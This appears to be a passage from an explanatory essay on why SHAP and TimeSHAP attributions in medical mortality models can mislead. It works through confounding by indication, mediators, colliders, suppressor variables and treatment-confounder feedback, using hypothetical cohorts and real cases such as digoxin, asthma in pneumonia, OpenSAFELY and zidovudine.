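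In their low-confounding setting, a patient with a 15% risk of death had a 30% chance of treatment, and a patient with a 75% risk had a 60% chance. In the high-confounding setting, those chances were 15% and 85%. They measured effects as odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that treatment lowers the odds of death. An odds ratio of 0.6 would reduce the typical patient's risk from 35% to 24%, which is a large benefit. With no adjustment for severity, the simulated studies found:

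| True odds ratio | No confounding | Low confounding | High confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Under low confounding, the very effective treatment seems to do nothing. Under high confounding, it seems to increase the odds of death by 60%.

Sjoding and colleagues then adjusted for severity scores that varied in quality, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. With a score of 0.70 and high confounding, the average study found no benefit from the treatment whose true odds ratio was 0.6. For a treatment with no effect, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients reported statistically significant harm under low confounding, and nearly 90% did under high confounding. In studies of 10,000 patients,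 the share that falsely found harm rose quickly to 100% as the scores got worse.

An AUROC of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent these errors. The best severity scores in intensive care exceed this in general use, and one, APACHE IV, has reached 0.89. But scores often become less accurate in particular groups of patients, and researchers sometimes adjust only for a list of chronic diseases, such as the Charlson index, which had an AUROC of 0.63.

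Other studies cannot safely use 0.76 as a threshold, however. When Sjoding and colleagues simulated mostly patients at clearly low risk and a few at clearly high risk, large studies with high confounding needed a score with an AUROC of 0.85. In the invented cohort, fully recorded severity has an AUROC of only 0.64 for predicting death, yet adjusting for it recovers the treatment effect exactly, because severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and death. I take this to mean that how well a score predicts death matters less than how well it captures the doctors' reasons for treating.

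A prediction model's AUROC also cannot show whether a treatment helps or harms patients, because part of the model's accuracy may come from using the treatment as a sign that a patient is at high risk.

### Digoxin in records and in trials

We can compare adjusted observational results with randomised ones for digoxin, an old heart drug. *Effect of Digoxin Therapy on Mortality in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* combined observational studies of people with an irregular heart rhythm. After adjustment for factors such as age, other diseases and other drugs, the death rate was still 17% higher in patients taking digoxin than in those not taking it (95% confidence interval 13% to 22%), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

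Randomised trials do not show this harm. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (2015) found a neutral effect on mortality in trials, and a lower rate of hospital admission across all study types. It concludes that biases in who receives the drug limit the value of observational data, whatever statistical analysis is used. According to *Digoxin the good and the bad*, doctors usually give drugs of this type as a second choice, to their sickest patients.

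The European Society of Cardiology (2026) described a trial in which cardiovascular deaths were about as common with low-dose digoxin as with a placebo. AJMC (2026) summarised pooled results from three trials with 9,013 patients, in which digoxin or the related drug digitoxin reduced episodes of worsening heart failure by 25% and had no detectable effect on mortality. The drugs therefore help some patients, even though the observational records make digoxin appear to increase deaths.

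The comparison is imperfect because the trials in these two reports enrolled people with heart failure, while the 17% figure comes from people with atrial fibrillation, for whom trial evidence is scarce. Digoxin could actually be more dangerous for them. Still, the prescribing pattern is a good reason to doubt the 17% figure, and a mortality model trained on the same records could easily give digoxin a positive attribution.

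### Treatments that go to healthier patients

Confounding by indication can also make a treatment look better than it is. Surgeons may refuse to operate on patients too frail to survive, and oncologists may withhold chemotherapy for similar reasons. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, surgeons prefer to give donor hearts to non-smokers, which would make transplantation look more successful than it is.

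A second hypothetical hospital has 500 severe and 500 mild patients, whose risks without treatment are again 50% and 20%. This time the treatment is harmful, adding 10 percentage points to every patient's risk. Doctors give it to 400 of the mild patients but only 100 of the severe ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Mild, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
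| Severe, untreated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Mild, untreated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All treated | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| All untreated | 500 | 220 | 44% |

The death rate is 8 percentage points lower among treated patients. If treatment is the model's only input, its SHAP value is −0.04 for every treated patient, so the harmful treatment looks protective. As in the first hospital, adding a partly accurate severity marker to the model would shrink the error but might not remove it.

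Hammad and colleagues' definition of confounding by indication covers reasons to withhold or switch a treatment as well as reasons to start it. In one of their examples, some drugs in a class can cause kidney failure, so doctors steer patients with vulnerable kidneys towards a drug in the class without this risk. More of that drug's users then develop kidney failure, which makes the safe drug look dangerous. The same decisions should make the risky drugs look safer than they are, because the most vulnerable patients no longer take them.

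The direction of the error therefore depends on why doctors gave or withheld the treatment, and those reasons may not be in the data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example in machine learning is a disease that looked protective because of the treatment it prompted. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them to hospital and treat the others at home. One of the project's methods produced simple rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

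Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. The prediction of low risk was therefore accurate for patients who received this care. But a hospital that used this prediction to send people with asthma home would have removed the care that made their risk low.

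In the pneumonia data, the model used asthma as a sign of good care because theTreatment was missing from the record while the danger, asthma, was there. The cohort has the opposite gap. Its records include the treatment but not the danger that prompted it, so the model uses the treatment as a sign of danger.

The explanation is very plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its 46 inputs describe the patients' histories, examinations, laboratory results and X-rays, but not their treatment. Another account of the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, qualifies the doctors' explanation with "probably". The doctors also suggested that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Van Geloven and colleagues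 call the intensive-care explanation likely.

The project predated SHAP. The asthma pattern appeared in the rules, in a logistic regression, and two decades later in the additive model that Caruana and colleagues built. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They were sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment.

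In the simpler models, the researchers could fix the problem by changing asthma's negative weight to zero or a positive number. This works only if someone already knows that the weight is wrong, and the data do not show the correct weight. The newer model also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but recommended further investigation before editing those terms.

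### How often do treatments rank high?

Vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, are probably the clearest example in current models. Doctors give them to patients in shock, many of whom die despite treatment, so a patient's need for them strongly predicts death.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of adults with sepsis, 64 of which explained their models, most often with SHAP. Vasopressor use was among the predictors these explanations highlighted most often, along with age, lactate and measures of organ failure. Mazza and colleagues warn that vasopressor dose and mechanical ventilation may reflect severity of illness or confounding by indication.

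The review shows that models commonly rank a treatment near the top, but it does not count how many studies found this. The studies are also not fully independent, because 69 of the 75 used versions of MIMIC, a database from one Boston hospital. If vasopressors keep appearing in the rankings, that is partly because researchers keep analysing many of the same patients, treated by the same doctors.

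*Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) covers a wider group of 176,344 intensive-care stays from MIMIC and a database of American hospitals. Its model updates each patient's risk of death every hour. Vasopressors ranked among the 20 most important variables for predicting death within the next 24 hours in both databases. In one patient who died, norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, had consistently high attributions while the predicted risk was high.

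These attributions came from integrated gradients, not SHAP. The method resembles GradientSHAP but follows a single path, which here runs from an artificial record of zeros to the patient's own record. According to the study, the result probably reflects how ill the treated patients were, and it cannot directly inform treatment decisions.

Several studies that did use SHAP have similar rankings. *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction* ranked mechanical ventilation first and vasopressors second. *Predicting mortality in intensive care unit patients with CAUTI*, which covers urinary infections from catheters, ranked drugs that support the circulation first. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which covers patients with severe brain conditions, ranked ventilation second and vasopressors sixth. These examples cannot show how common the pattern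 is.

Researchers increasingly warn readers not to interpret SHAP values as treatment effects. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of sepsis with liver injury, gives this warning about its own SHAP values and points out that vasopressor use depends on treatment decisions and is not purely a biological measurement.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool*, give the most detailed example with SHAP. They studied 6,051 patients aged 65 or over who had low blood oxygen after surgery, of whom 30.4% died in hospital. Vasopressors had much higher average SHAP values than any other input. Zhou and colleagues suggest confounding by indication as a possible reason and state that SHAP values do not imply causality.

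The model's inputs make that explanation more convincing. An automatic selection procedure reduced 57 candidate variables to 25, keeping five drugs that support the circulation but no blood pressure readings or general severity scores. The model's information about whether a patient was in shock therefore came largely from the drugs that doctors had used to treat it.

Zhou and colleagues have turned this model into an online calculator, where a clinician enters a patient's details and gets an estimate of the patient's risk of death. If the clinician changed the norepinephrine entry to "no", the estimated risk would probably fall, as it did for the woman on blood pressure tablets. The calculator has no field for blood pressure, so it would not show how stopping the drug affects the patient's blood pressure.

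## Can an attribution mislead when the treatment is not confounded?

A randomised trial removes confounding by indication, so comparing the death rates of its two groups estimates the treatment effect. A prediction model trained on the same trial instead compares treated and untreated patients who are alike on every other input. If the drug changed one of those inputs, this comparison leaves out part of the drug's effect.

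### An antibiotic that works by lowering lactate

A hypothetical trial randomly gives an antibiotic to half of 1,000 patients with a severe infection. Staff later measure each patient's blood lactate, which is often high when the body is short of oxygen. The antibiotic cuts the chance of high lactate from 60% to 30%. The risk of death is 30% with high lactate and 10% without it, and the antibiotic affects survival only through lactate.

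| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, high lactate | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Antibiotic, normal lactate | 350 | 35 | 10% |
| No antibiotic, high lactate | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| No antibiotic, normal lactate | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All given the antibiotic | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| All not given it | 500 | 110 | 22% |

The antibiotic lowers the risk of death by 6 percentage points. But a model with both inputs will learn

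f = 0.10 + 0.20 × high lactate

Patients with the same lactate have the same risk whether or not they received the antibiotic, so the antibiotic drops out of the formula and its marginal SHAP value is zero for every patient. Its conditional SHAP value for a treated patient is −0.015, a quarter of the real effect. Adding the treatment before lactate lowers the average prediction from 0.19 to 0.16, and adding it after lactate changes nothing, so the conditional value is the average of −0.03 and 0.

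The benefit missing from the antibiotic's contribution appears under lactate, a blood test. With marginal SHAP, lactate contributes +0.11 when it is high and −0.09 when it is normal. These contributions average −0.03 among treated patients and +0.03 among untreated ones, a difference of 6 points. A chart of them would therefore show the lives saved by the antibiotic as an effect of lactate.

Without lactate, the model would be f = 0.22 − 0.06 × treated, and the antibiotic's SHAP value for a treated patient would be −0.03, which at least has the right sign. Developers would have a good reason to include lactate, since it raises the model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.66, but including it makes the drug's attribution less informative.

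The zero is correct as the antibiotic's effect on survival by routes other than lactate, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know its effect by all routes. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend using only predictors measured before treatment, because the treatment cannot have affected them. That is difficult for a model that updates its prediction every hour. It is harder still if doctors also use lactate to choose the next treatment, because lactate is then a confounder as well as a mediator.

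### Smoking and death from COVID-19

A mediator had a similar effect in one of the largest studies of the pandemic. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the primary care records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19. They reported hazard ratios, which here compare the death rate of current smokers with that of people who had never smoked. A value below 1 means that smokers died at a lower rate. The result depended on which other factors they adjusted for:

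| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio for current smoking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 | 1.05 to 1.23 |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| The main model, with many diseases | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.97 |

Respiratory disease, the mediator here, accounted for much of the change. Williamson and colleagues warn in the published paper that an estimate adjusted for such consequences of smoking cannot be interpreted causally. In *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) objected that an earlier version described "a slight protective effect" in current smokers.

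Policymakers at first took the result as evidence that smoking protected people. According to van Geloven and colleagues, this nearly led France to exclude smokers from its policies for shielding people at high risk. Yet France's public health council had concluded in May 2020 that smoking was associated with more severe disease and higher mortality in COVID-19 patients, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le tabac est bien un facteur aggravant de Covid selon le HCSP* reported.

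France did remove other groups from its list of vulnerable people that August, including those with hypertension or chronic respiratory disease, and cited only the English study in support. A court later overturned the decision. *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further problem with the study, which combined the risk of catching the virus with the risk of dying once infected. In the paper's invented example, people with respiratory disease stay at home because they fear infection. This halves their risk of catching the virus, but they are four times as likely to die if they do catch it, so their overall death rate is only twice that of other people. Sending them back to work on the basis of this figure would end the isolation that had kept it low.

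Mediation may not fully explain the smoking result. A later cohort study, *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, repeated its analysis using smoking status from five years earlier. People who smoked at that time were more likely to die of COVID-19, but less likely to be admitted to hospital or intensive care with it.

### Why one model cannot give every input's effect

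The underlying mistake is to read the result for each of a model's inputs as the effect of that input. Epidemiologists call this the Table 2 fallacy, because medical papers often print these results in their second table. Each effect needs its own adjustment, since a variable can be a confounder for one input and a mediator for another.

In the English study, the hazard ratio for hypertension fell from 1.09 when adjusted for age and sex to 0.89 in the main model, mostly because of the adjustment for diabetes and obesity. The hazard ratio for smoking fell in a similar way. However, obesity can cause high blood pressure, so adjusting for it may have removed confounding, whereas adjusting for respiratory disease removed part of smoking's effect. The hazard ratios alone don't show whether an adjustment removed confounding or part of an effect.

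Even in the correct model of the invented cohort, f = 0.20 + 0.30 × severe − 0.10 × treated, the coefficients measure different kinds of effect. The −0.10 is the full effect of treatment, but the 0.30 is not the full effect of severe illness, because severe illness also makes treatment more likely, and treatment lowers the risk. The death rates of severe and mild patients, 42% and 18%, therefore differ by only 24 points. A SHAP bar chart likewise places all of a model's inputs side by side, as if their attributions measured the same kind of effect.

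Tennant (2020), in *Table 2 Fallacy*, stresses that the English study used a completely transparent additive model. Anyone could see its coefficients, but people still misinterpreted them. *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* calls such analyses descriptive and a starting point for specific causal studies. That is a fair defence of the research, but a reader who sees only the table may not know that the analysis is descriptive.

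### Why obesity can look protective in heart patients

An attribution can also mislead because of who is in the data. Several models trained only on patients with heart disease have predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients than for others, a pattern known as the obesity paradox. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that doctors should not therefore advise patients with heart disease to gain weight. They suggest that obesity caused the heart problems of many of the obese patients, while the others were more likely to have a different, more dangerous cause, perhaps a genetic one.

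For example, in an invented population of 10,000 people, half are obese, and a harmful gene affects 20% of both the obese and the non-obese. Nothing causes both obesity and death, so there is no confounding.

| Group | People | With heart disease | Risk of death with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Obese only | 4,000 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Gene only | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
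| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 45% |

Obesity adds 5 percentage points to a heart patient's risk of death, with or without the gene. But two-thirds of the heart patients who are not obese carry the gene, compared with one-third of the obese ones. The death rate is therefore 30% for the non-obese patients (180 of 600) and 25% for the obese patients (375 of 1,500). If a model trained on these patients has only obesity as an input, it will give obesity a negative SHAP value in every obese patient.

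Heart disease is a collider here. Obesity and the gene are unrelated in the whole population, but they become associated when we look only at people with heart disease, as ear and throat infections did among the clinic's patients. Selecting these people also hides that obesity causes heart disease. Of the 5,000 obese people, 7.5% die with heart disease, compared with 3.6% of the rest.

The gene is only one possible explanation, since serious illness can also make people lose weight. Still, the example shows that selection alone can reverse the sign.

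Selecting which patients a model is trained on can make its attributions misleading even when the treatment was randomised. Suppose a trial gives half its participants a tablet that keeps many of them out of hospital, and a developer trains a model only on the participants admitted to hospital. The treated patients who still need admission may have the most dangerous infections, so the tablet could look harmful.

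### A large breakfast and a diabetes test

In the next example, the misleading input has no effect on the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who ignores a doctor's request to skip breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The test result is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. We can measure C in grams, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and it has no connection with how much they eat that morning.

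From these assumptions, Martin and Haufe derive the best possible prediction:

P(diabetes | G, C) = σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4 × C − 109.3))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. For a glucose reading of 135, the formula gives:

| Carbohydrate eaten | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 37% |
| 40 g | 98% |
| 60 g | 66% |
| 80 g | 7% |

A large breakfast is a harmless explanation for a high reading, so the patient who ate 80 g probably does not have diabetes. Conditional SHAP averages the change in probability from learning the breakfast before and after the glucose reading. Learning it first leaves the probability at the average of 15%, because breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. Learning it after the glucose reading lowers the probability from 37% to 7%. Breakfast's attribution is therefore about −15 percentage points. Glucose contributes about +7, and together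 they account for the difference between the average of 15% and this patient's 7%.

A chart would therefore correctly show carbohydrates as the strongest evidence against diabetes in this patient, but someone could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider because breakfast and diabetes both raise it, so the two become associated once the model holds the glucose reading fixed.

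Marginal SHAP would also give this patient's breakfast a negative contribution, because it changes the carbohydrate entry without changing the glucose reading. In reality, eating another 20 g of carbohydrate would have raised the reading by 8, leaving G − 0.4 × C and the prediction unchanged.

A treatment can get a misleading attribution even when it is assigned at random. Paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection that causes it. Suppose a trial gives paracetamol to half the patients at random, and a model then predicts serious infection from temperature and paracetamol use. A temperature of 39°C is stronger evidence of serious infection in a patient who has taken paracetamol, because it would be higher without the drug. Paracetamol would therefore get a positive attribution for serious infection even though it did not cause any.

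In Martin and Haufe's second example, a real cause gets an attribution with the wrong sign. They simulate data in which a high BMI raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and BMI and diabetes both affect two blood sugar measurements. When the explanation covers BMI and both measurements, a high BMI gets a negative attribution. On its own, a high BMI correctly predicts a higher risk of diabetes. But among patients with the same blood sugar, a high BMI partly explains the readings, so diabetes is less likely. Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley, which uses a causal diagram to avoid this problem.

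### How an unrelated variable improves a prediction

Breakfast is useful to the diabetes model because it accounts for a part of the glucose reading that is unrelated to diabetes. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Similarly, if you weigh flour in a bowl, you can't tell how much flour there is from the bowl's weight alone, but you need to subtract that weight from the reading on the scales to get the weight of the flour.

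*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the outcome, let X₂ be a variable unrelated to it, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. A model that uses X₁ alone makes errors, but X₁ + X₂ equals Y exactly. The perfect model therefore gives X₁ and X₂ equal weight, although X₂ has no association with the outcome.

Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the same reading may be unusual at 30 and ordinary at 80. A model can use age to correct for this, and age will then receive an attribution even though the disease is equally common at every age.

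Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions cannot be used reliably for scientific discovery or for choosing treatments unless a non-zero score guarantees that the input is associated with the outcome. Both marginal and conditional SHAP can give a non-zero score to an input that has no such association. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found an exception in a linear example, where the suppressor received no credit if the value of a set of inputs was R², the share of the variation in the outcome that those inputs explain. Martin and Haufe reply that this holds only for that example and a particular approximation. The case above supports them. If Y and X₂ vary equally, X₁ alone explains half of the variation in Y, and X₁ and X₂ together explain all of it. X₂ therefore adds nothing when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its average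 contribution is 0.25.

One remedy is to relate each input to the outcome separately, without holding the others fixed. Breakfast would then correctly get no credit for predicting diabetes. But this would miss inputs that matter only in combination. For treatments in ordinary care, it would also bring back confounding that holding other inputs fixed can remove. The invented cohort shows this confounding when treatment is the only input.

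### Misdescribing the model and misreading the description

Some attributions describe the model itself inaccurately. KernelSHAP may sample too few coalitions, or TimeSHAP may merge two important events whose contributions cancel. Better computation or different settings can correct these errors.

The negative attribution for breakfast is different, because the diabetes model does lower its prediction when the carbohydrate entry rises and the glucose reading stays the same. The mistake is to interpret the attribution as the effect of breakfast on patients. Calculating the attribution more precisely would not correct this mistake.

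The antibiotic example shows that the two kinds of accuracy can conflict. The drug's marginal SHAP value of zero correctly describes a model that ignores it, but an unwary reader may conclude that the drug does nothing. The same reader could think that the model uses the antibiotic after seeing its conditional value of −0.015, which is a correct sign that treated patients do better.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) draws a related distinction between an input's influence on a model's decision and its statistical relation to the outcome. Breakfast influences the diabetes model but is not statistically related to diabetes. A treatment effect is a third quantity, and in the invented cohort it has the opposite sign to the statistical relation between treatment and death.

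The usual tests of explanations check only whether they describe the model. A common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the predictions become. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly will pass. Removing breakfast from the diabetes model would make its predictions worse, and a researcher could report this as proof that the explanation was right.

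## What changes when treatment and illness influence each other over time?

After starting a drug, doctors usually look at the next test results before deciding whether to continue it, change the dose or stop. The earlier treatment may have changed those results, so each decision can depend on the effects of the last one. Epidemiologists call this treatment–confounder feedback. It means that confounding cannot be removed in the usual way, by comparing patients who have the same value of the confounder.

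HIV is the standard example. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and doctors use the CD4 count to judge how far the disease has advanced. Suppose a doctor decides in January whether to give a patient an antiviral drug, measures the CD4 count in February, and then decides about the drug again. The causal diagram has these arrows:

- January treatment → CD4 count
- CD4 count → February treatment
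- CD4 count → death
- January treatment → death
- February treatment → death

The arrows do not form a loop, because January's treatment and February's treatment are separate variables.

The CD4 count is a confounder for February's treatment, because a low count makes both treatment and death more likely. It is also a mediator for January's treatment, which may save lives by raising the count. If a model leaves the count out, February's treatment becomes a sign of advanced disease. If the model includes it, comparing patients with the same count hides part of the benefit of January's treatment, much as lactate hid the antibiotic's benefit.

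Real diagrams usually need two more arrows, one from hidden immune damage to the CD4 count and one from that damage to death. The count is then also a collider. Among patients with the same count, January's treatment becomes associated with hidden damage, which can make the drug look harmful or helpful even if it has no effect on death.

### A trial of a drug that does nothing

*Causal Inference* illustrates this with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV. In the first month, each person has a 50% chance of treatment. In the second month, people with a low CD4 count have an 80% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. The outcome is a health score, where higher is better. Treatment raises CD4 counts but has no effect on anyone's score.

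| Early treatment | CD4 count | Untreated later | Treated later | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 2,400 | 1,600 | 84 |
| No | Low | 2,400 | 9,600 | 52 |
| Yes | High | 4,800 | 3,200 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 1,600 | 6,400 | 44 |

People treated in both months have an average score of 54.7, compared with 68.0 for people never treated, so the drug appears to lower the score by 13.3 points. This comparison does not account for the CD4 count, which influenced who got treatment in the second month.

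Adjusting for the count does not solve the problem. Among people with a high count, those treated in both months score 76 and those never treated score 84. Among people with a low count, the scores are 44 and 52. The drug now appears to lower the score by 8 points in each group, although its true effect is zero.

The 8 points come from hidden immune damage. Early treatment reduced the share of people with a low count from 75% to 50%. Anyone whose count is still low despite treatment probably has a badly damaged immune system. A high count is also less reassuring in someone who took the drug, because the drug may have raised it. So at either level of the count, people treated early are in worse underlying health than people who were not.

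### What TimeSHAP would report

The best possible prediction from these records is

f = 84 − 8 × early treatment − 32 × low CD4 count

Later treatment drops out because it adds no information once the model knows the other two inputs. If the model does not have the CD4 count, its best predictions are instead:

| | Untreated later | Treated later |
|---|---|---|
| No early treatment | 68.0 | 56.6 |
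| Early treatment | 68.0 | 54.7 |

Leaving out the CD4 count, a confounder, makes later treatment appear to lower the score by 11 to 13 points. Including it correctly removes that apparent effect, but makes early treatment falsely appear to lower the score by 8 points.

TimeSHAP would report the 8-point drop that the network associates with early treatment as a negative contribution. People in the trial received treatment 57.5% of the time across both months, so the drug's background value is 0.575. If the network's response is linear between 0 and 1, early treatment contributes −8 × (1 − 0.575) = −3.4 points for a person who received it. If the analyst sets the background value to zero instead, the contribution is −8 points.

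A better network would not help, because the formula above already predicts as well as these inputs allow. A network that learned the formula less accurately might even get closer to zero by accident. *Causal Inference* makes the same point about regression, which can give a false effect even when its formula is correct.

TimeSHAP goes wrong because it leaves the later CD4 count unchanged when it switches off the early treatment. If these people had gone without early treatment, more of them would have had a low count. The same formula gives the correct effect, zero, once the count changes with treatment. With no treatment, 25% of people have a high count and 75% a low one, so the average score is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. With treatment in both months, half have a high count and half a low one, so the average is also 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60.

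Two months is a short record. Hernán and Robins warn that the potential for large bias grows when feedback between treatment and illness occurs at many time points, and an intensive-care model may have hundreds.

Errors in the treatment record add another source of bias. Suppose doctors consider January's treatment when they choose February's, but the record of January's treatment is sometimes wrong. The analyst then cannot fully adjust for January's treatment, and February's may seem to have an effect when it has none. This can happen even if the errors are random, although random errors in recording a treatment are often thought to make its effect look smaller.

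### Zidovudine and the CD4 count

Feedback of this kind made zidovudine, one of the first HIV drugs, appear to increase the risk of death. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) used data from a study of homosexual and bisexual men in four areas of the United States, who had a check-up every six months. The analysis included 2,178 HIV-positive men who had no AIDS-defining illness and were not taking antiretroviral drugs at the start. Half of the men were followed for more than 69 months. During follow-up, 1,296 men started zidovudine and 750 died.

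A low CD4 count predicted both death and starting zidovudine, and taking zidovudine predicted later CD4 counts. The count was therefore a confounder that earlier treatment could change. Hernán and colleagues compared the death rates of men on and off the drug in four ways, where a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate on zidovudine:

| Method | Mortality rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
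| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for characteristics at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Also adjusted for the latest measurements, by ordinary regression | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weighted for the latest measurements | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Many of the men started zidovudine because they became sicker during the study, so the drug still looked harmful after adjustment for their condition at the start. The weighted analysis suggests that zidovudine reduced the death rate by about 30%, though the confidence interval extends almost to no effect.

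The ratio of 0.4 makes the drug look even better, but Hernán and colleagues say that it has no causal interpretation. One reason is that the latest measurements included red blood cell count, which zidovudine can lower by causing anaemia. A shortage of stem cells in the bone marrow can also cause anaemia, and may make death more likely. Among men with the same low red cell count, those on zidovudine are less likely to have this shortage, so the drug looks more protective than it is.

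### How the weighting works

Hernán and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting, which adjusts for the CD4 count without comparing people who have the same count. The hypothetical trial shows how it works:

1. For each person and each month, find the probability of the treatment that the person actually received, given their history up to then.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the person's whole treatment history.
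3. Give the person a weight of 1 divided by that probability.
4. Compare the weighted averages for the treatment histories of interest, with no further adjustment for the CD4 count.

For people who were treated in both months or in neither, this gives:

| Treatment | CD4 count | People | Probability of history | Weight | Weighted people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither month | High | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 3.33 | 8,000 | 84 |
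| Neither month | Low | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 10 | 24,000 | 52 |
| Both months | High | 3,200 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 5 | 16,000 | 76 |
| Both months | Low | 6,400 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 2.5 | 16,000 | 44 |

The weighted average is 60 in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero. Untreated people with a low CD4 count were rare, and their large weights let them also represent the similar people who were treated. In the weighted population, the CD4 count no longer predicts treatment and is therefore no longer a confounder. The analyst does not need to hold it fixed, so the effect of early treatment stays intact.

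Researchers running a trial know these probabilities because they chose them, but Hernán and colleagues had to estimate them. For each month in which a man had not yet started zidovudine, they used a regression to predict whether he would start, based on his baseline characteristics and his latest CD4 count, other blood counts and symptoms. They assumed that men who started the drug stayed on it.

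After 24 months, the estimated probabilities of the men's treatment histories ranged from 0.002 to 0.939, so one man could have counted as 500 people. To keep a few men from dominating the result, the researchers replaced the numerator of each weight, which was 1, with the probability of the same history given only the man's starting characteristics. The treatment weights at 24 months then ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. A second set of weights corrected for men who left the study. A weighted regression on 143,194 months of follow-up then compared death rates with and without zidovudine, adjusting for the starting characteristics but not for later CD4 counts.

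The weighted result still assumes that the researchers measured every confounder, which Hernán and colleagues concede is never exactly true. It also requires positivity, which would fail if, for example, doctors in intensive care treated every patient whose blood pressure collapsed. There would then be no untreated patients with collapsed blood pressure to receive the large weights.

A later study provides some reassurance about weighting. In *The effect of combined antiretroviral therapy on the overall mortality*, the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration (2010) followed 62,760 people in Europe and the United States to study treatment with combinations of HIV drugs. The hazard ratio for death was 0.79 without adjustment for changes during follow-up, 0.83 with ordinary adjustment, and 0.48 with weighting (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.57). The collaboration notes that in earlier work on the time to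 AIDS, weighted estimates from HIV cohorts had matched the results of randomised trials, while conventional estimates had not.

Compared with weighting, ordinary adjustment made combination therapy look less effective and zidovudine look more effective. So when treatment and illness influence each other, an analyst cannot assume that a treatment's attribution errs in a known direction.

### It came first and scored high

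TimeSHAP shows when each event happened, which an ordinary SHAP chart usually does not. Time order rules out some explanations, since a drug given on Tuesday cannot have caused a collapse on Monday. But if the patient later died, time order does not show that the drug helped to cause the death, even if the drug has a large positive contribution. The doctor may have given the drug because of the collapse, which also came before the death and could have caused it.

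Recent events often get the highest attribution scores because a patient's latest condition is usually the best guide to what will happen next. Staff also add drugs, raise doses and connect machines as patients deteriorate. The hours before a death are therefore likely to contain both the highest scores and the most treatment, even if every treatment helped.

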